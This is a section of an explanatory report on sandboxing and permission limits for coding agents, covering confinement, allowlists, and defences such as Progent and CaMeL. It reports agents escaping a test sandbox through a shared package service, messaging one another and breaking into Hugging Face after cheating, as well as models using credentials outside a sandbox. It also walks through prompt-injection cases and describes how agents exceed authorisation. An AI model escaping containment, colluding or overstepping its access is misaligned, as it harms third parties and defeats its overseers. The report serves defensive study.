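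The file limit in this design mainly restricts writing. An agent may still be able to read a key stored elsewhere on the machine, and then only the network limit prevents a leak. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns developers that an agent's code can use any files, credentials and network access available in its environment. It recommends running the code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and using separate environments for users who must not share data.

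The two products have different defaults on a user's own computer.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | Yes | No, the user turns it on through the /sandbox menu |
| Where can commands write? | Usually the current workspace | The current working directory |
| What can commands connect to? | Nothing, unless the user enables network access | Approved servers, through the proxy |

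Codex users can add more writable folders, allow or block specific domains, and let certain commands run outside the sandbox. When OpenAI's staff use Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox on Linux needs two supporting programs that the user may have to install first.

Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% among Anthropic's own staff. Having fewer prompts probably helps people pay attention, since testers caught fewer dangerous commands after answering many prompts. But the 84% figure does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. The remaining prompts may also be harder to answer. For example, to decide whether an agent may contact an unfamiliar address, a user needs to know who owns it.

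### The confinement problem

The idea of restricting a program without judging its purpose is much older than coding agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer can stop the program from reading any other data, but the program might still pass on what it was given. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

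He wanted a method that would work for any program, so the customer would not need to find out whether the program was trustworthy. This is also the main advantage of sandboxing a coding agent. A sandbox also avoids the problem of undecidability, because the operating system checks each connection attempt as it happens.

Lampson's simplest rule is total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. He thought it would work but called it "quite impractical", since even ordinary requests to the operating system can carry information out. He described three kinds of channel through which data might leak:

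- Storage that the confined program can write and another program can read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill for using the program, which its owner has to receive.
- Covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For example, a program could signal to another by making the computer run faster or slower.

A more practical rule allows a confined program to call other programs if each one is either trusted or also confined. The rule is demanding because a trusted program must not leak data or help a confined program leak it. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

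He also noted that a program may stop working when it is confined. This is often the more immediate problem for coding agents.

### A backup needs a way out

Suppose the company runs its agent in a sandbox with no network access. The sandbox blocks every attempt to copy the customer records to outside storage, whether it is a backup or a theft, so its miss rate is 0% and its false-positive rate is 100%. The company then permits connections to its cloud provider's storage service. Every backup succeeds, but so does every theft that uses a bucket at the same provider, where anyone can open an account. The false-positive rate falls to 0% and the miss rate rises to 100%. The two rates add up to 100% in both cases, as they do for an approver that sees only the command.

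Lists of permitted destinations often include services where customers can upload files. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in restricted environments with a list of 205 domains, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web. The list includes Amazon's cloud addresses, Google's cloud storage and GitHub, a site where developers share code. Engineers constantly download software from these places, so a list without them would disrupt ordinary work.

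The study also gives a harmless example of how much such a list lets through. One task needed a language model from Hugging Face, whose site was not on the list. The researchers solved it by downloading identical files from an allowed Amazon storage address. An engineer would call this a sensible workaround, but it also bypassed the block on Hugging Face.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic has revised its designs after failures involving permitted outbound paths. Anthropic still argues for fixed limits on files, network and execution rather than relying only on prompts or the model's behaviour.

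A narrower list could distinguish the backup from the theft by permitting only the company's own bucket, since Amazon's storage addresses usually contain the bucket's name. Like auto mode's list of trusted buckets, this list supplies information that the command lacks. But somebody has to keep it up to date, and a user who can edit it can add their own bucket. The list also doesn't control what goes into an approved bucket, so an agent could still copy payroll files to one that the whole company can read.

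Lampson proposed letting the customer decide what goes through legitimate channels. For the backup, a fixed program outside the sandbox would do the copying. The company would choose the files and the bucket in advance, and the agent could only ask for the backup to start. Planted instructions could not redirect the copy, and the agent would never need the key. This suits a job that is the same every night, but a company would have to write another program for each new job, and people use coding agents largely to avoid that.

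Other infrastructure work has the same difficulty. An agent can't release a new version of a website without reaching the live servers, or replace an expired key without reaching the service that issues keys. Caper's trial runs can't complete these jobs either, because they take place with the network off. Once the sandbox permits the connection, it can't control what the agent does on the remote system, where only the limits on the agent's credentials still apply.

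### How much agents accomplish under restrictions

Davidovich and colleagues measured how much restrictions hindered agents on 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. They tested twelve models, each in a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, under three levels of restriction. At the loosest level, the agent had full administrator rights and open internet access. The middle level took away only the administrator rights. The strictest level also limited network access to the 205 domains and made most of the file system read-only. Each agent attempted each task three times per level. The researchers did not tell the agents about the restrictions, so an agent discovered them only when something failed.

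Every agent did worse and cost more at the strictest level, but by very different amounts. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose the most, by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21%. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost rose the least, by 16%, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points. A company that chooses a model by its score in an unrestricted test may therefore choose badly for a restricted environment.

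Seven tasks became impossible. Six explicitly required the agent to write to a protected part of the system, and the seventh needed a file available only from Hugging Face. The table shows the results for the remaining 82.

| Outcome | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
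| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights caused about three-quarters of the loss. The further limits on files and network added only another 1.8 points to the loss on these tasks, but they are also why seven tasks were impossible.

The sandbox mainly hurt performance on tasks where the benchmark's standard solution broke a rule. On those 32 tasks, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and the average cost was 2.6 times as high. On the other 50, the success rate fell by only 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A company could estimate a sandbox's effect before running any agents by checking which of its routine procedures still work inside the sandbox.

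The agents rarely gave up. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refused connections each. The researchers read 200 restricted runs on two of the tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when normal installation failed. The workarounds kept the success rate at 84% on one task, but on the other it fell from 90% to 29%. The typical cost roughly tripled on both tasks.

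These results are encouraging for ordinary programming, since agents still completed most of the tasks under fairly strict rules, but they are less informative about infrastructure work. Terminal-Bench scores an agent by the state of its own environment at the end of a run, so it does not test whether the agent can back up a company's records or update its live servers. Davidovich and colleagues also measured only how much the restrictions hindered the agents, not whether the restrictions would stop an attack.

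### The break-in at Hugging Face

Persistence helps an agent work around a missing software package, but it also contributed to the best-documented sandbox failure so far. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of software flaws, when the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI had designed the environment to isolate each agent. Every run had its own container, agents working on different tasks were not supposed to communicate, and none had direct access to the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that supplied approved packages. Many agents shared this service, which could reach the internet to fetch them. OpenAI had also switched off many of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full abilities.

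The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the inquiry with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

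According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They started with login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how agents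 got their answers, so the attack did not help them.

Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and declined to take part. Others had the same doubts but continued after another agent told them to go ahead. Once the agents had a way out of the sandbox, containment depended on such decisions, which a sandbox should not have to rely on.

METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on one week in July, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note in the text. METR did not check OpenAI's separate report.

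The design broke Lampson's rule because the confined agents could call the package service, which was neither confined nor secure enough to trust. OpenAI acknowledges that withholding direct internet access "proved insufficient" when agents could reach shared services that had it. The messages were also a storage channel of the kind Lampson described, because many agents could write to and read from the same service.

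Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to such a service was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI said that some tests need software packages or web pages, and that it had weighed usefulness against the threat as it understood it then. Supplying every package in advance would have removed this route, but each task would have needed more preparation.

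OpenAI also had warnings, including one in late May, when one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access during training. In late June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the package service, and they decided not to stop the run. In early July, the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI removed the access they had gained, added restrictions and resumed the tests on July 7, the day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

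### OpenAI's changes by November

OpenAI first stopped the ExploitGym tests and removed the package service from the affected research environment. In August it announced that risky code would have to run in virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network control. The second layer matters because agents may find a flaw in the first, as they did in July. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying this incident in detail, and a future incident may look different.

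These measures did not solve the problem. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access.

In October, OpenAI cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training, and they now use a stored copy of the web, as Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The agent can read web pages without contacting outside servers, which keeps much of the internet's usefulness for research. A stored copy would not help an agent that has to upload a backup or update a live website.

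OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that the company had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. Their findings concerned escapes from virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. By November, OpenAI could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This helps only after somebody notices an escape, and in July that took days.

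### Models that find a gap

A sandbox can also fail without being attacked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. One case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

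An operator can catch some of these errors by testing the sandbox before the agent starts. Davidovich and colleagues did this in every run. Their software attempted forbidden actions, tried several ways around the restrictions, and discarded the run if a required check failed. These checks would probably catch an open internet connection, but not an unknown flaw in a permitted service.

No sandbox is certain to hold, so it also matters whether a model exploits a gap. Anthropic tests this by deliberately weakening a sandbox and counting how often the model uses credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer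 Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the result as a lower tendency to escape. The test measures what a model does when a way out is available, and is weak evidence of whether it could break out of a sound sandbox.

The improvement is large, but some of it may come from models recognising the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice in 43% of the transcripts from a separate set of Anthropic's behaviour tests. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so the 3.1% may be too low for real work. It may also be too high, because Anthropic built the scenarios to offer a way out, which most ordinary tasks do not.

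Even at 3.1%, an agent in a leaky sandbox would use outside credentials about once in every 32 such situations. The damage it could do would depend on what those credentials allowed.

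## Limiting the agent's permissions and credentials

A cloud service enforces a key's limits no matter who uses the key, including an agent that has escaped its sandbox. If the agent's key can only add files to one backup bucket, the agent can do little damage with it. With an administrator's key, the agent could delete every server the company rents.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

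Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, under which every program and user should have only the rights the job requires. They also recommended granting access item by item instead of listing what is forbidden, so that "the default situation is lack of access", as *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes them. Coding agents usually start from the opposite default, with access to the user's files, credentials and network connections.

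Companies rarely follow the principle of least privilege closely, even for people. They settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). This leaves many permissions unused. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out a narrower set of permissions for each task, and even a very capable agent cannot misuse a credential that was never issued.

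Permissions that a program doesn't need are especially dangerous when it takes instructions from others. Norm Hardy gave the classic example in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and which also held the billing records. A user who wasn't allowed to change those records told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system had checked the compiler's permissions but not the user's. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, because it used its own authority on behalf of someone who lacked it.

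Prompt injection can turn a coding agent into a confused deputy. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported case in which instructions planted in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The attacker had no access to those repositories, but the agent did through its token. A traditional GitHub token of this kind gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach, although summarising the open issues in one repository takes just two read-only tools.

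A token that could only read that one repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve another repository. People who repeatedly have to extend an agent's permissions are likely to grant broad ones to save time.

### Four ways to write a limit

The table applies four kinds of limit to the nightly backup of the customer records.

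| Limit | Rule for the backup | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of commands | The agent may run the copying program | Copying any file to any bucket |
| Rules on arguments | It may copy only the records directory, and only to the company's bucket | Other programs that can use the same key |
| Short-lived credential for one resource | The key works for an hour and only adds files to that bucket | Misuse of the bucket within the hour |
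| Policy written for the task | The agent gets the rights this backup needs and no others | Mistakes by whoever writes the policy |

Lists of forbidden commands fail because the same effect can be written in many ways. A list of allowed commands is safer if its entries are narrow, but many Claude Code users write rules that cover a whole programming language. A list of allowed commands also blocks anything its author did not foresee. In a small banking test in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict list of allowed actions cut completed tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The list also blocked seven calls prompted by planted instructions, but none of the attacks in this test had succeeded without it.

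Rules that check a tool call's arguments can distinguish between actions that use the same tool. *Ajar* describes a user who asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The rent is scheduled payment 7, and it should rise from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has added an instruction to the notice to redirect payment 6, a music subscription, to the attacker's account. Both changes use the tool for updating scheduled payments, so a rule that names only the tool must either allow or block both. A rule that allows changes only to the amount of payment 7 blocks the attack and allows the rent increase.

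*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also describes limits on the data a tool returns, from which software can remove sensitive fields, and on the rights an agent passes to a subagent.

*Lingering Authority* (2026) addresses permissions that an agent keeps after the step that justified them. For example, an agent might need to contact a package server only once, to install a library, but still have that access hours later. The paper's system, PORTICO, withdraws the permission when the step ends and rejects later attempts to use it.

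Parkinson and colleagues would also put a price on rights, so that an agent has a reason to choose the narrower option. An agent would start with a small baseline and borrow more from a limited budget, within bounds set by its owner. Borrowed rights would expire. In their illustration, a right to read costs 1, a right to write costs 3 and a right to administer costs 9. A multiplier then raises the cost as the agent accumulates three risky features: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things. If the agent has a share *f* of these features, the multiplier is

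1 / (1 − *f*)

This is 1.5 for one feature and 3 for two. The system refuses any request that would combine all three. A feature stays on the agent's record for the whole session, even after the permission expires, because an agent that has read a secret still has it in its context. Under this rule, an agent could make the backup, which needs sensitive data and an outgoing connection, only if it had read no untrusted text in that session. A nightly job could easily meet that condition, but much debugging could not. Nobody has tested the proposal yet.

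A policy written for one task can be much more precise than an ordinary permission. Web services often use a standard called OAuth to act on other services for a user, and it might grant a general right to transfer money. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, instead treats a request to send $100 to Bob as permission for that transfer alone. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a longer account, explains that the agent has to look up any detail the request leaves open and submit a more exact task. Otherwise the service blocks the call.

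Even a policy written for one task can be too broad when several agents share it. In an example from Bouras and colleagues, planted instructions lead an agent that runs a project's tests to propose a harmful change. A shared policy allows the change because the real repair also requires permission to edit the code. Giving each agent separate permissions blocks it, since the agent that runs the tests has no reason to edit the code.

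### Progent: rules that cannot widen without approval

Writing such policies by hand for every task would take more work than it saved. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write them and use conventional software to keep the model in check. Their example begins with a user who asks an agent to do whatever Alice's latest to-do email says:

1. The policy-writing model reads the request and allows only a search for that email.
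2. The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rights to read emails and post messages.
3. A program called an SMT solver, which checks logical formulas, compares the old policy with the new one. The new policy would allow calls that the old one did not, so it needs approval.
4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model limits messages to that name. The solver confirms that this only removes rights, so the change takes effect at once.
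5. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy gives no right to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

The planted instruction might also cause the policy-writing model to propose letting the agent send email. The solver would detect that this expands the agent's permissions, and an approver could refuse it. The model's mistakes therefore can't expand those permissions without approval.

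Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, the researchers simulated a careless user by automatically approving every policy change that expanded the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes expanded permissions, so the reviewer would have far fewer decisions to make than someone who approves every action.

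These figures come from agents built on GPT-4o, and newer models resist the benchmark's attacks much better. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against *Ajar*'s undefended agent, which ran on a newer Claude model, so a low success rate for that attack no longer shows that a defence works. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a program that keeps rewriting an injection until it succeeds. Of the five defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks against a GPT-4o-mini agent, only Progent still worked against the rewritten ones. Across defences, attacks succeeded most often when the user named no action and told the agent to follow whatever a document said, as in the request about Alice's email.

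### CaMeL: a plan made before reading untrusted text

Progent checks each call an agent proposes. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, prevents untrusted text from influencing which calls the agent plans. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's three parts. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A second, quarantined model extracts values from untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls, and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each call, the interpreter checks these labels against the security policy.

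Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The program has three steps: read the channel, extract the address and send the message. Text planted in the channel cannot add a step, because the planning model never reads it, but it can still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. A policy that forbids messages to addresses from untrusted sources would stop this. It would also stop the message to Bob, because his real address came from the same channel and has the same source label.

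This design lowers task completion by different amounts for different models. In *Ajar*'s tests, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed from 86.6% to 64.9% with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 77.3% to 73.2% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend for an extended version of CaMeL, with smaller reductions for stronger models. That trend is better supported because it comes from five models, though they were tested on different tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also much slower than defences that filter text or add warnings to the prompt.

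Peters-Gill and colleagues mainly studied what happens when several agents work together. In their example, each agent runs CaMeL. A coordinating agent asks a database agent for details of job applicants, then tells a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. Somebody has planted an instruction in the database. It doesn't affect the first two agents' plans, but the coordinating agent includes the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treats the entire message as its user's request and also emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

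In Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent ran it separately. No attacks succeeded against the extended version, which sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The researchers left CaMeL's security policies empty, so these results come only from keeping untrusted text out of the plan.

CaMeL checks policies as the program runs, so an agent may do a lot of work before it reaches a forbidden step. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before it runs. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, their system detects when a plan lacks that approval and has the planning model add it. The system also blocks some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

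CaMeL probably suits office tasks better than debugging. An agent that fixes failing tests has to read the error message before it can decide which file to change, and CaMeL keeps untrusted text like error messages away from the planning model. The planning model can include alternative steps in its program, but only for errors it can predict.

### Measuring the rights left open

An attack can fail because the defence blocked it or because the agent ignored the planted text. In the second case, the agent may still have permissions that a better attack could use. *Ajar* measures those permissions directly. It takes ordinary AgentDojo tasks, generates tool calls that each task needs and others that it doesn't, and checks which ones the defence would allow.

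Each unneeded call has a weight that depends on its potential harm. The weight is 1 for a reversible call that affects only the user, such as reading the wrong file, and 3 for a reversible call that involves someone else. Irreversible calls have a weight of 9 if they affect only the user, and 27 if they involve someone else or money. Over-privilege leakage is then

leakage = total weight of the unneeded calls allowed / total weight of all unneeded calls offered

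Suppose a defence receives four unneeded calls. It denies a payment to a stranger (weight 27) and allows the other three (weights 3, 1 and 1). Its leakage is 5/32, or about 16%, although it allowed three of the four calls. If it had allowed only the payment, its leakage would have been 27/32, or about 84%.

Sufficiency is the share of required calls that the defence allows, averaged over tasks. Either measure is easy to improve alone, as with the miss rate and the false-positive rate.

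The table shows results for five defences, with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions or writing the policies. Permission Assistant checks each call against the user's request. In AC4A, a model writes a policy at the start of the task, and the policy stays fixed after that. The last two rows are reference points built from the known solutions.

| Defence | Leakage | Sufficiency | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
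|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | – | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| List of the right tools, any arguments | 35.5% | 100% | – | – |
| List of the right tools and arguments | 0.2% | 91% | – | – |

Progent and AC4A differ by less than one percentage point in leakage but by 37 points in tasks completed. A company that compared only how tightly they limit an agent would consider them equivalent, yet AC4A would leave about half the work undone. *Ajar* shares an author with AC4A, so its comparison is unlikely to be biased against AC4A.

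Sufficiency does not predict task completion very well either. Permission Assistant allowed more of the required calls than Progent, but it lowered task completion by 11 points, while Progent did not lower it at all. A single refusal can make a task fail if every later step depends on the refused call.

Leakage depends heavily on whether a policy restricts arguments. A reference policy that names the right tools but leaves their arguments open has 35.5% leakage, while one that also fixes the arguments has 0.2%. Progent gets closer to the lower figure by narrowing its policy as the agent learns more. When the researchers froze its first policy, leakage rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, and sufficiency hardly changed. The 10.3% figure counts each call only at the earliest point where it could occur. When calls were counted at every step of the task, as in real use, Progent's leakage was 3.4%.

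Auto mode's leakage of 30.1% is close to that of a list of tool names. It would be 53.7% if all calls had equal weight, which means that much of the leakage consists of fairly harmless calls. Anthropic designed auto mode to block dangerous actions in software work, not to limit an agent to the minimum its task needs. Even so, auto mode would have allowed the calls required for 74 of 581 attacks (13%), compared with 34 of 609 (6%) for Progent.

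The order of the other four defences is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap, and rerunning a defence on identical input changed between 2% and 9% of its decisions. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels that mark a call as needed or unneeded, and the rest depend on *Ajar*'s rules. None of the tasks involve software engineering.

### Who writes the limits

Several of these systems have a model write the policy. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, published in May 2026, tests whether models can do this for 120 command-line tasks. For each task, a model had to list the files that an agent should be able to read, change or run. Leading models often left out permissions that the task required and also granted access to sensitive files that it didn't need.

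Making the models more cautious overall would not fix both errors. More reasoning didn't help either, as it made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake, so a model that granted too much kept doing so. A two-step method worked better. The model first works through the task to list everything it might need, then checks whether each item is justified and how sensitive it is. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and reduced successful attacks for all the models tested.

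Software can also check whether a permission is necessary by removing it and repeating the task. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the rule files that tell coding agents how to work on a project, because attackers can use those files to request excessive permissions. If the agent produces working code without a requested permission, the file is suspicious. The method caught all 314 attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless files (3.5%). It requires a repeatable task with reliable tests, so it would be hard to use on a one-off change to a live database.

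Developers could also train agents to use fewer permissions, since many use more than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *DelegationBench* (2026) reports that agents exceeded their authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs on a separate benchmark, more often under ordinary pressure than because of prompt injection.

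Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, rewarded a small model for finishing tasks and penalised it for using more authority than necessary. On 500 tasks not used in training, the share of runs completed safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, and the share with excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from completing more tasks. Tu and Tu generated all the tasks with the same system and selected the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run reached 98% and the other two reached 86%. They recommend using this training alongside approval checks and sandboxes, not instead of them. The training also can't restrain an agent whose user deliberately asks it to steal.

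Users could write the limits themselves. In Yan's experiment, the group that did so was the least protected, mostly because participants chose to be asked for approval and then approved actions that overreached. Their rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them. Participants might have been better protected if they had chosen "never" more often, though that would also have blocked some of the work they wanted done.

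Rules about consequences, such as "never delete anything", also require software to recognise which tools can delete. The model that Yan tested identified the main action of 90 out of 100 unfamiliar tools, but it identified every action for only 69. It worked from each tool's description, which an outside developer may have written carelessly or dishonestly.

The company is better placed than the user or a model to set the agent's maximum access to the customer records, because it knows which buckets it owns and can issue the key. A model could then narrow that access for each task.

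### A theft that needs the same rights as the job

Limiting an agent's permissions can block a dangerous task while allowing a legitimate one only if the two need different permissions. A policy based on the user's request can set suitable limits when the request is honest. But if a thief asks the agent to copy customer records to his own storage bucket, the policy will grant permission to do so. Shi and colleagues designed Progent, a system for controlling agents' permissions, on the assumption that the user is honest, and they explicitly exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires.

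A limit set by the company would block the thief's bucket, but not a misuse that fits within the limit. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules for tool calls and that stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. Planted instructions could still divert payments to people the user had paid before. In another case, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request. The policy allowed both because payments to known payees and messages to named addresses are normal.

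Suppose a company regularly sends its customer records to an outside auditor. The access key for these transfers must be able to read every record and upload to the auditor's account. An employee with that key could send the same records to the same account as a favour to a friend at the auditing firm, without any extra permissions. A limit that permits every legitimate transfer also permits every theft like this, however precisely the company writes it.

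Narrow rights still limit the damage from such a theft. The employee cannot use the auditor's key to read payroll files or delete the originals. If the auditor needs only last month's transactions, the company can issue a key that reads only those, so the employee cannot use it to read older records.
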